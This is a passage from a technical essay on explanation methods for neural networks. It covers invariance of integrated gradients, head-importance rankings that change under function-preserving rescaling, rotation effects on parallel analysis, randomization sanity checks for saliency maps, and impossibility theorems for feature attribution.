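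This does not make IG unreliable, because the two lists describe different features. A rotation preserves every scan and every prediction but changes what the features are, so it isn't admissible for a statement that names a region. It is admissible for a statement about a whole group of features if it mixes those features only with each other, because IG's total for the group then stays the same.

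Scheffel and Sihag use this fact to handle an ambiguity in the eigenvectors. Many of the lower-ranked eigenvectors explain almost equal amounts of variation, so a slightly different sample of people can rotate them into one another, and a separate attribution for each would mean little. They therefore report a single attribution of 16.8% for eigenvectors 2 to 68. The leading eigenvector is stable, and it pointed in almost exactly the same direction when they re-estimated it from resampled participants.

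An eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary, because $v_k$ and $-v_k$ describe the same pattern. A sign flip changes the sign of both factors in $I_k$, so the attribution stays the same.

As a check, they altered the scans and ran the network again. Keeping only the leading pattern left a group difference of 0.296 years per year, close to its attribution of 0.312. Removing only that pattern left 0.062, close to the remaining attribution of 0.063. The network responds to the pattern roughly as IG indicates, but this doesn't make the eigenvectors the right features and the regions the wrong ones.

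The network's design gives some reason to treat the eigenvectors as special, since each filter stretches or shrinks the input along them. But the activation functions between the filters act on regions and can mix the eigenvector patterns again. The eigenvectors also depend on the units of the inputs. Scheffel and Sihag first divided each region's thickness by its standard deviation. Without this step, if they had recorded one region in much smaller units, its large numbers would have dominated the leading eigenvector. A common scale is easier to justify for brain regions, where every input is a thickness, than for inputs as different as age and income.

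## Transformers rewritten without changing their outputs

An engineer can rewrite the numbers inside a network as well as re-encode its inputs. Researchers also take measurements inside the network, for example by ranking attention heads by the size of their gradients or counting the separate patterns in the activations. Two studies from 2026 rewrote transformers without changing their outputs and checked whether such measurements stayed the same. Kim tested gradients with respect to the weights, and Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested a count of components in the activations. Both used symmetries of the architecture, which preserve the mechanism as well as the function, so even someone who wants an explanation to describe the mechanism should expect the measurements not to change.

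### Rescaling an attention head

An attention head's query weights $W_Q$ and key weights $W_K$ affect the outputs only through their product, so we can multiply the first by a positive number $c$ and divide the second by $c$:

$$(c\,W_Q)\,(c^{-1}W_K)^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

The outputs stay the same, but the gradients do not. Let $L$ be the loss, the error that training reduces, and let $W'_Q = cW_Q$ and $W'_K = W_K/c$ be the new weights. By the chain rule,

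$$\nabla_{W'_Q} L = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla_{W_Q} L, \qquad \nabla_{W'_K} L = c\,\nabla_{W_K} L$$

Adding 0.1 to a large weight is a smaller relative change than adding 0.1 to a small one, so it affects the loss less.

Suppose a head has a single query weight of 2 and a single key weight of 3, and the loss rises at a rate of 5 as their product increases. The gradient for each weight is 5 times the other weight. We can score the head by the joint norm of the two gradients, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

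| | Original | Rescaled with $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Query weight | 2 | 6 |
| Key weight | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient for the query weight | 15 | 5 |
| Gradient for the key weight | 10 | 30 |
| Joint norm | 18.0 | 30.4 |

Another head with two weights of 4 and the same rate of 5 would have a joint norm of 28.3, so it would rank above the first head in the original file but below it in the rescaled one.

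We still need the raw gradients to predict how a particular file will respond to training. If a training step subtracts a thousandth of each gradient from its weight, the first head's product falls from 6 to 5.94 in the original file and to 5.82 in the rescaled one. The gradients are misleading only as a measure of how much a head matters to the model's current predictions.

### Why any ranking is possible

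Let $q$ and $k$ be the sizes of a head's query and key gradients. After rescaling, its joint norm $S$ is

$$S(c)^2 = \frac{q^2}{c^2} + k^2c^2$$

The score $S$ has its minimum, $\sqrt{2qk}$, when $c^2 = q/k$, and it grows without limit as $c$ becomes very large or very small. A head can therefore have any score at or above its minimum, which is 17.3 for the first head in the example.

Kim proves from this that the heads can be ranked in any order without changing the model's function, provided that each head has its own scale and neither of its gradients is zero. Kim picks a number larger than every head's minimum, then assigns each head a target above that number, in any desired order. Each head can reach its target with a suitable $c$. In some recent models, several query heads share one key head, so any rescaling has to apply to the whole group, and the theorem applies to groups instead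 of single heads.

Kim applied this construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier. Scales between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of the layer's 12 heads by gradient size. No prediction changed, and no logit moved by more than 0.00001. If rescaling is admissible, the claim "this head has the largest gradient, so it matters most to the predictions" is meaningless in Suppes's sense.

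### The audits

The theorem shows what someone could do with well-chosen scales, but Kim's experiments used scales fixed in advance and measured how much the rankings changed. Kim began each audit by checking that the rewritten model gave the same logits and predictions, apart from rounding. This check needs precise arithmetic, and Kim used 32-bit numbers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), which uses a related rescaling, found that a mathematically exact rewrite drifted by about 3% in a 16-bit format.

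The main 66 audits covered layers of text classifiers trained on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. Each audit rescaled either the query and key weights or the value and output weights, which carry information out of the head, using scales from 0.125 to 10 across a layer's 12 heads. In the median audit, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three. Two random picks of three heads from 12 also have a median overlap of one head, so under such strong rescaling the rankings before and after agreed about as well as random ones.

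The rewrite also affected a step in privacy-preserving training that shortens an example's gradient if it is longer than a set limit. In the median audit, the gradients of 20.8% of the examples moved from one side of the limit to the other.

Other kinds of model gave similar results. The median overlap was 1/3 for an image classifier and for two sizes of GPT-2, and 1/2 for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters.

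These rankings matter when someone uses them to prune a model, removing parts to make it smaller. In 14 audits, Kim rescaled every layer of a classifier and used the gradients to choose which 15% of its heads to remove. The largest difference came from ELECTRA, which classified film reviews as positive or negative with 95.18% accuracy before pruning.

| Weights used for the ranking | Heads removed | Final-layer heads kept | Accuracy after pruning |
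|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 of 144 | 0 | 50.92% |
| Rescaled | 22 of 144 | 2 | 94.84% |

The two selections shared 18 heads and differed in only four, but the model pruned with the ranking from the original weights performed close to chance, while the other performed almost as well as before pruning. There is therefore no reason to assume that the original weights give the right ranking, since an arbitrary rescaling happened to produce a much better one.

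Recomputing the gradients after each removal does not solve the problem. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a method for pruning heads with gradient norms, recomputes its scores because removing one head changes the gradients of the others. Kim tested recomputation on RoBERTa, another text classifier, by removing the seven highest-ranked heads in each of four rounds. Final accuracy was 68.63% with the original weights and 82.11% with the rescaled ones.

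### How much happens without deliberate rescaling

Scales from 0.125 to 10 are a stress test, well beyond the imbalance Kim measured in eight public models. For each head, Kim calculated the factor that would make the paired weight matrices equally large, where 1 means they already are. The factors ranged from 0.837 to 1.077 overall, and from 0.918 to 1.055 for query and key weights. Training did not seem to make the imbalance worse, since its median and maximum stayed the same to three decimal places when Kim fine-tuned DistilBERT for three epochs.

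Kim also ran milder tests with scales from 0.5 to 2. The table gives the results for RoBERTa on three GLUE tasks when Kim rescaled the value and output weights. Overlap is the number of heads in both selections divided by the number in at least one, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the two pruned models, in percentage points.

| Task | Lowest 15% removed: overlap | Gap | Highest 15% removed: overlap | Gap |
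|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 18.47 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.63 | 17.89 | 0.33 | 7.35 |

Mild rescaling always changed the selection, but it affected accuracy by less than one point in three of the six cases. Pruning normally removes the lowest-ranked heads, and in that setting only MRPC showed a large gap.

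Kim recommends the mild range as a test because it includes the imbalance found in public models, and concludes that a ranking that fails the test could change under variation as large as that imbalance. This conclusion is too strong, because the range is much wider than the imbalance. A factor of 0.837 changes a gradient by about 19%, while a factor of 0.5 doubles it. A direct test would compare the ranking from a public file with the ranking from the same file after balancing. Kim's closest result is for AdamW, a common training method, on one layer of RoBERTa. Balancing the weights first hardly changed the direction of the next training step (a cosine similarity of 0.995), while the strong rescaling changed it considerably (0.676). This suggests that natural imbalance has a small effect, at least in that layer.

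Larger scales do occur when engineers compress models. *QServe* (2024) describes a system that stores each number of a key vector in 4 bits. This is inaccurate when some entries of the keys are about ten times larger than most others, as they are here. The system therefore divides each key entry by the square root of its largest size and multiplies the matching query entry by the same amount. It builds both changes into the weights. An entry ten times larger than the rest gets a factor about 3.2 times larger. These factors differ between the entries of one head, whereas Kim used one factor per head, but they change the gradients in a similar way. *HiFA4* (2026) rescales the queries and keys in the same way while the model is running, so the stored weights do not change.

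A common way to rank heads also avoids the problem. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) multiplies each head's output by a mask variable and measures how sensitive the loss is to that variable. Rescaling the weights inside the head does not change the head's output, so it cannot change this sensitivity. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) shows that the score equals a product of activations and their gradients, in which the factors of $c$ cancel. Kim's results count against raw gradient norms, and Kim says they do not cover scores of this kind.

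### Scores that survive rescaling

Kim tested several replacements for the raw gradient norm. The most direct is function-space ablation, which removes a head's contribution and measures how much the logits change. If $z(x)$ are the model's logits and $z_{\setminus j}(x)$ are the logits without head $j$, the score is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\, \lVert z(x) - z_{\setminus j}(x) \rVert^2}$$

This depends only on the outputs of the full and reduced models, but it requires an extra run of the model for every head.

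A score that takes less compute multiplies the size of each weight matrix by the size of its gradient. In the example, the query weight's score is 2 × 15 = 30 before rescaling and 6 × 5 = 30 after. The factor of 3 cancels, just as a change in the input's unit cancels in gradient times input.

Balancing instead fixes the scale before anyone computes a gradient. Each head gets the $c$ that makes its two weight matrices equally large:

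$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert W_K \rVert}{\lVert W_Q \rVert}}$$

Both weights in the example become $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45, whichever version we start from. With balancing, all three methods gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 audits, and the pruning choices were identical in all 14 whole-model audits. But balancing is a convention. A rule that made every query matrix twice as large as its key matrix would be just as stable, and it could rank the heads differently.

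Balancing and the product of sizes handle multiplication by a number, but a pair of matrices also allows more general changes. LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning large models, adds a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $B$ by $BG$ and $A$ by $G^{-1}A$ leaves the product the same. Some researchers score the parts of this product separately, one for each column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$, and remove the least important. A change of basis can make these parts arbitrarily large. For example, both of these sums give the same matrix for every number $t$:

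$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-t\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&t\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If $t$ is 1,000, removing one part has an enormous effect, although the model with both parts is the same as before.

Kim therefore defines a score for the whole product. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the gradients for the two factors, and let $P = B^\top B$, $Q = AA^\top$ and $\Psi = D_A A^\top$. The score $I$ is given by

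$$I^2 = \lVert P^{-1/2} D_A \rVert^2 + \lVert D_B\, Q^{-1/2} \rVert^2 - \lVert P^{-1/2}\, \Psi\, Q^{-1/2} \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ adds up the squares of a matrix's entries and $P^{-1/2}$ is the inverse of the square root of $P$. In the example with one query and one key weight, each of the three terms is 25 in both versions, so $I = \sqrt{25 + 25 - 25} = 5$. This is the rate at which the loss changes with the product. In general, $I$ measures how fast the loss can change when the product varies among matrices of the same rank, and Kim proves that no choice of $G$ affects it. The inverses exist only if both factors have full rank. The score also gives no ranking of the separate parts, which have no definite size until someone chooses a basis.

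### Counting components with parallel analysis

Karasan studied a gradient-free measurement used in a procedure for checking whether a text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. When a language model processes the text, its activations form a table with one row per token (a word or part of a word) and one column per coordinate. The procedure estimates how many patterns in this table are more than noise and scores the text by how much of the answer's activations lies within those patterns.

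To count the patterns, it uses parallel analysis, which *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes as one of the most popular methods. Parallel analysis starts from the eigenvalues of the table's covariance matrix, called the spectrum. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one pattern, or component. The method then shuffles each column separately, so each coordinate keeps its values but loses its relation to the others, and computes the eigenvalues again. Karasan repeated this 50 times. The largest component counts as real if its eigenvalue is above the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. The method compares the second component's eigenvalue with the second-largest eigenvalues in the same way, and so on, and stops at the first component that fails.

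Rotating the activations does not change their spectrum, but it can change the spectrum of the shuffled tables. Suppose the activations of 192 tokens have two coordinates, with half the tokens at one point and half at another. The activations then vary along only one direction. Before the rotation, this direction lies along the first coordinate axis. After a rotation by 45 degrees, it lies halfway between the two axes.

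| | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each coordinate | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Eigenvalues | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Threshold for the largest eigenvalue | 2 | About 1.14 |
| Components counted | 0 | 1 |

Before the rotation, shuffling doesn't change the eigenvalues, because the first column keeps its variance of 2 in any order and the second contains only zeros. The observed eigenvalue of 2 therefore cannot exceed the threshold. After the rotation, the two columns are perfectly correlated. Shuffling destroys almost all of this correlation, so the largest eigenvalue usually falls to just above 1, below the observed 2, and the component counts as real.

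More generally, Karasan proves that if each column has mean zero and $S$ is the covariance matrix, the average covariance matrix of the shuffled tables is $\text{diag}(S)$, which keeps the variances and sets all other entries to zero. A rotation $R$ turns $S$ into $R^\top S R$, which has the same eigenvalues but generally a different diagonal, and the thresholds depend on that diagonal.

Such rotations preserve a transformer's outputs if the surrounding weights rotate too. *QuaRot* (2024) uses them so that 4-bit numbers can represent a model's activations more accurately. However, *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the rotation changes the outputs if a model normalizes a layer's output and multiplies its entries by different learned factors before adding it to the residual stream.

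### Three incompatible properties

One might hope to repair parallel analysis with a better way of producing the reference tables. Karasan proves that no procedure that uses only the observed table can have all three of these properties:

- It keeps the set of values in every column exactly as it was.
- It is equivariant under rotations, so rotating the data rotates the reference tables in the same way.
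- It can change the covariance matrix, as it must to remove the relations between columns.

The first two properties provably exclude the third. A rotation can turn any direction into the first coordinate, so a procedure that keeps the values in every column after every rotation must keep the values along every direction. These values determine the whole cloud of points, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold. The reference table must then contain the same rows as the original, perhaps in another order, so its covariance matrix is the same.

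| Procedure | Keeps each column's values | Equivariant | Can change the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle every column separately | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shuffle whole rows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draw random noise with the same total variance | No | Yes | Yes |

Using random noise that is equally strong in every direction can therefore make the count independent of rotations, but this noise doesn't preserve each column's own distribution. The theorem assumes that any rotation can be applied without changing the model's outputs, which is true of models with RMSNorm. Models with layer normalization allow fewer rotations, and for them Karasan constructs a separate example in which the count changes from 0 to 1.

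### Five models and 75 comparisons

Karasan tested five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using questions about company filings, scientific papers and general knowledge. Each question came with two texts, only one of which contained the evidence. Karasan made five rotated versions of each model and checked that their outputs matched the original's. There were 75 comparisons, one for each combination of model, kind of question and rotation, and each used 100 texts.

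In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of the texts. Most changes were small. The original counts had a median of 39, and the median change was 2. But in the median comparison, these changes also changed 26% of the procedure's decisions about whether a text contained the evidence.

Shuffling is random, so the results might vary even without rotation. As a control, Karasan repeated the analysis with a new random seed on 1,200 texts. This changed only 74 counts and no decisions.

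The full procedure divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before counting, and this step also depends on the coordinate system. In another control, Karasan skipped the division and only subtracted each coordinate's average, which guarantees that rotation does not change the observed eigenvalues. Rotation still changed 1,141 of 1,200 counts, so the shuffled tables must have caused these changes. With the division included, every coordinate has the same variance in any rotation, so this cause largely disappears. The changes in the full procedure therefore come from the division itself, from finer differences between the shuffled tables, or from both, and the experiment cannot separate these.

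The 26% figure also depends on the threshold score above which a text counts as containing evidence. Karasan set this threshold using the original model and kept it for the rotated versions. The rotations lowered the number of texts above the threshold about four times as often as they raised it, so some of the changed decisions may reflect a general shift in the scores, which a new threshold could correct. A new threshold could not correct everything, because in the median comparison the two texts for a question swapped order in 10% of cases, and the threshold does not affect their order.

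Two alternative scores avoid the problem by using only the inner products between tokens. If the table $X$ becomes $XR$, then

$$(XR)(XR)^\top = X R R^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

because $RR^\top$ is the identity for a rotation. These scores changed by less than 0.0000001. They were also about as good at telling the two kinds of text apart. The chance that a text with evidence scored higher than one without was typically 0.697 and 0.712 for the two invariant scores, and 0.703 for the score based on parallel analysis. The dependence on coordinates therefore brought no visible benefit. None of the three was clearly better than the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which reached 0.689 and needs no look inside the model.

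### Why input gradients do not change

Neither rewrite changes the gradient with respect to the input, because that gradient depends only on the function the network computes. Kim confirmed this on an image classifier by rescaling all its layers and comparing the pixel gradients for 32 images before and after. The cosine similarity was at least 0.99998, and rounding caused the small differences.

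Unlike hidden activations, pixels have fixed units. Rewriting the weights doesn't change the pixels or their units, so the rate of change per unit of brightness keeps its meaning.

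## Whether invariance makes an explanation faithful

A method that gives every feature an attribution of zero, for any model and input, passes every invariance test. Its attributions are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, for every baseline and after any rewrite of the weights. It also passes equivariance tests, because a blank heatmap looks the same after a shift. It fails completeness, but would satisfy it if it instead divided the difference in output between the input and the baseline equally among the features. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that such uniform scores also satisfy continuity and implementation invariance. They conclude that axioms cannot establish whether an explanation agrees with how a model works, so researchers have to test this on the model itself.

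An invariance test checks whether a method gives the same explanation in two cases where it should, so a method that produces the same explanation for every case always passes. A faithful explanation must also change when what it describes changes.

### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this second demand into two tests. In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output down to the input, and also each layer on its own. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. If a heatmap for CT scans stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

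They ran the tests on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on small networks for digits and pictures of clothes.

| Method | Result with random weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The heatmaps changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The heatmaps hardly changed |
| Gradient times input, IG | The heatmaps looked similar, but the signs changed |

For IG, the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar as more layers became random. When the ranking included signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The absolute rankings stayed similar because black pixels always get zero attribution with a black baseline, so the outline of a white digit appears regardless of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using any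 model.

They described their tests as a search for invariances. Every explanation method ignores some changes to the data and the model. If a task requires the method to respond to one of those changes, a user can reject it.

Not every change of weights should matter, however. Rescaling an attention head changes its weights but none of the model's outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, therefore propose that an explanation should respond to every change of weights that alters the function. The gradient fails this stricter test. In the network

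$$f(x) = w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_0 x + b_0) + b_1$$

changing $b_1$ changes every output but leaves the gradient alone. This is hardly a fault, since adding 3 to every output does not change how fast the output responds to $x$. It does not change the difference between two outputs either, so IG ignores it too. We have to know what an explanation describes before we can list the changes it must respond to.

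### Objections to the randomization tests

Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the test with random weights if one keeps the signs of the attributions. The outcome also depends on the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used ordinary classification tasks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained separate networks to recognize one or the other, so a good heatmap should highlight the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version.

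Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with using the tests to rank methods. The first is that noisy heatmaps score well. Researchers often compare heatmaps with SSIM, an index of structural similarity that depends on how two images vary together. Independent noise images don't vary together, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get nearly the best possible score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage.

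The other problem is that a partly randomized network keeps some of the original's behavior. If a pixel has no effect on the lower layers' output, randomizing the layers above can't make the network's output depend on it, so a faithful attribution for that pixel stays at zero. Strong activations also tend to remain important. If the activations in one group are ten times larger than those in another group of the same size, the chance under random weights that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomizing a layer were still correlated. They accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but recommend the tests only for detecting whether randomization has any effect on a method's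 explanations.

They also compared the tests with occlusion, which blurs the regions with the highest attributions and measures how far the prediction falls. On 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient, gradient times input and IG, although guided backpropagation does poorly under randomization. This doesn't prove that the randomization tests ranked the methods wrongly, because occlusion scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Tomsett and colleagues also found that different occlusion scores did not measure the same property.

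*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes two attempts to repair the test. One version averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it. Gradient-based methods then did worse, and the largest gap between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version measures how much the entropy of the attributions' histogram rises once all the weights are random, instead of comparing heatmaps. None of the ten methods tested was consistently the best.

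A method can pass both kinds of test without explaining anything about the model. Suppose a program runs a model on a fixed list of cases, turns the outputs into a random seed and uses that seed to draw a heatmap of noise. If we re-encode the inputs or rewrite the weights without changing the outputs, the heatmap stays the same. If we randomize the model, the heatmap changes because the outputs do.

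### Randomization tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use randomization tests, though some now treat them as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of an image classifier, but cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses the result only as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes a convolutional network and a vision transformer from the output down, and compares heatmaps for 565 photographs. It sets the similarity between two heatmaps to 0 if either is constant over the whole image. This rule is meant for methods that return a constant heatmap once the network is random, but it would also give a perfect score to a method that always returns zeros.

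In another 2026 experiment, the result depended heavily on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own heatmaps. After full randomization, the old and new heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. But the rank correlation between their patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For instance, the lists (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but opposite rankings.

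*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends methods whose heatmaps stay the same when the upper layers are randomized. It proves that their attributions align with the input even when the weights are random, and argues that the highlighted pixels must be important because the decision changes while the heatmap does not. This is a good reason to think that the heatmap describes what the lower layers pass on. But if the network's answer changes from "bird" to "boat" and the heatmap stays the same, the heatmap can't explain why the network chose either one.

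Researchers have also begun to use such checks on internal measurements. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) requires nine checks before anyone interprets a model's neurons with a given set of prompts. Two test whether the arithmetic or the sampling alone could have produced the result, and if either fails, nobody should interpret the neurons at all. The other seven show the limits of the measurement, such as how far it depends on the length of the prompts.

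### What IG and SHAP cannot tell a user

The noise program changes with the model but gives users no information they could apply. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that IG and SHAP have a similar weakness for questions about how a model behaves near an input. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise their score, or a doctor may ask whether the output responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

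The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models includes functions that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and continue as simple piecewise-linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

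Suppose a user decides from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer that the user's rule guarantees for every rising model, and $q$ the same for every falling model. The theorem then gives

$$p + q \leq 1$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit with ½ + ½, and so does always answering "it rises", with 1 + 0.

Models with a single feature are enough to explain the proof. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the question is about values between 0.9 and 1.1. Any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature an attribution of $f(1) - f(0)$.

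| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope from 0.9 to 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 1 | −3 |

Models A and B get the same attribution even though one rises and the other falls, so no rule based on the attribution can distinguish them. C behaves exactly like A near the input, but its attribution is negative. To build such models, one fixes the function near the input and changes it elsewhere until the attribution has the desired value. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for any local behaviour and any attribution.

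Adding more invariances can't fix this. IG satisfies implementation invariance and affine scale invariance, and baseline Shapley also satisfies ordinality, yet the theorem applies to both. If we change the feature's units and convert the baseline to match, A and B still have the same attribution and opposite slopes. An invariance axiom requires attributions to be equal in more cases, but the user's problem is that models that behave differently already get equal attributions.

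The gradient does separate A from B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always shows whether the output responds to a feature, provided the neighbourhood is small enough. So a method whose result changes with the unit can answer a question that the invariant methods cannot.

### Experiments and replies

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues first examined the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of these models.

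They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in both directions. This showed whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually responsive to the feature. In almost every case, SHAP and IG were close to guessing on these two questions. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, which rarely matters by itself, so the image results may not apply to larger regions.

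A defender of IG can correctly reply that it was designed to divide up a difference from a baseline, not to predict what happens near the input. This fits the view that attributions are answers to contrastive questions. But people also use attributions to make predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

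Taimeskhanov and Garreau attribute the theorem to very general assumptions. They would drop completeness and the dummy axiom and keep only linearity. They start with attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and add these up to explain a whole model. One resulting method gives a feature the model's average output over all values of the other features. But dropping completeness does not by itself solve the problem, because for a model with one feature this average is just the output at the input, so A and B would both get 2 again.

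The theorem limits what a user can infer from the numbers an attribution method produces. Sarpong and Commey summarize it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is wrong because IG satisfies both completeness and linearity.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions by running the model on nearby inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than at rate $L$. To find out whether a feature can move the output by at least $\epsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, a user tries $n$ random values. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

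$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

### One number per feature is too few

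Srinivas and Fleuret explain why one list of numbers cannot describe both local behaviour and the total output. They consider piecewise-linear models, such as ReLU networks, which compute a single linear function $w^T x + b$ within each region of the input space. The gradient meets their condition of weak dependence, which requires the attributions to be the same everywhere within a region because the model computes the same function there.

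They also use a broader form of completeness, under which one must be able to recover the output from the attributions together with the input. They prove that no attribution can satisfy both conditions in general. With $D$ features, a linear function has $D$ weights and one bias, which makes $D + 1$ numbers, but an attribution has only $D$. For $f(x) = wx + b$, a single number would have to determine both $w$ and $b$, because it must give the right output at every $x$ in the region. (Strictly, the argument needs a condition such as continuity, since one could otherwise interleave the digits of two numbers to make one.)

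IG satisfies completeness, so it has to violate weak dependence. Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives:

| Input | IG | Larger attribution |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | $x_2$ |
| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | Neither |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | $x_1$ |

All three inputs lie in the region where the output responds three times as strongly to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two results counter-intuitive. These results are correct as shares of the difference from the baseline, because $x_2$ had the steeper slope on the first part of the path. But they would mislead anyone who reads them as measures of local importance.

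Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to attribute part of the output to the network's biases. For a ReLU network with biases $b$,

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^T x + \nabla_b f(x)^T b$$

The proof starts with a network without biases. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the output equals the gradient times the input. The proof then treats biases as additional inputs. The feature gradients and the bias contributions make up the full-gradient, which satisfies both conditions. For $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where the slope is zero, the full-gradient attributes the output of 1 to the outer constant.

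However, the split between features and biases depends on the zero point of the input. For the temperature model in Celsius, the formula assigns 1 to the temperature and 0 to the bias. In Fahrenheit, it assigns 9.89 and −8.89, although the weather and the prediction are the same. A method can therefore satisfy both of Srinivas and Fleuret's conditions and still fail the simplest test of invariance. For images, they also combine the feature and bias attributions into a single heatmap called FullGrad, which is only an approximation because it again has one number per pixel.

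### A correct attribution that points in the wrong direction

Attributions can also mislead when someone wants to change several features together. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, give a minimal example:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$$

At the input (1, −1), the output is 2. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives (1, 1), which is correct for each feature separately. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output, and lowering $x_2$ from 0 to −1 adds another 1. But if a scientist treats (1, 1) as a direction and raises both features by the same amount, the output doesn't change, because the two effects cancel. Moving the input along the gradient, (1, −1), does increase the output.

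IG fails to give the direction in which the output increases because it is invariant to sign flips. For the model $x_1 - x_2$ at the input (1, −1), IG gives (1, 1), but the output increases along (1, −1). If we store $s = -x_2$ instead of $x_2$, the model becomes $x_1 + s$, the input becomes (1, 1), and the output increases along (1, 1). IG still gives (1, 1), which is now the correct direction. No attribution that is invariant to sign flips can give this direction correctly in both encodings. To do so, an attribution must be equivariant, so that flipping the sign of an input also flips the sign of its attribution.

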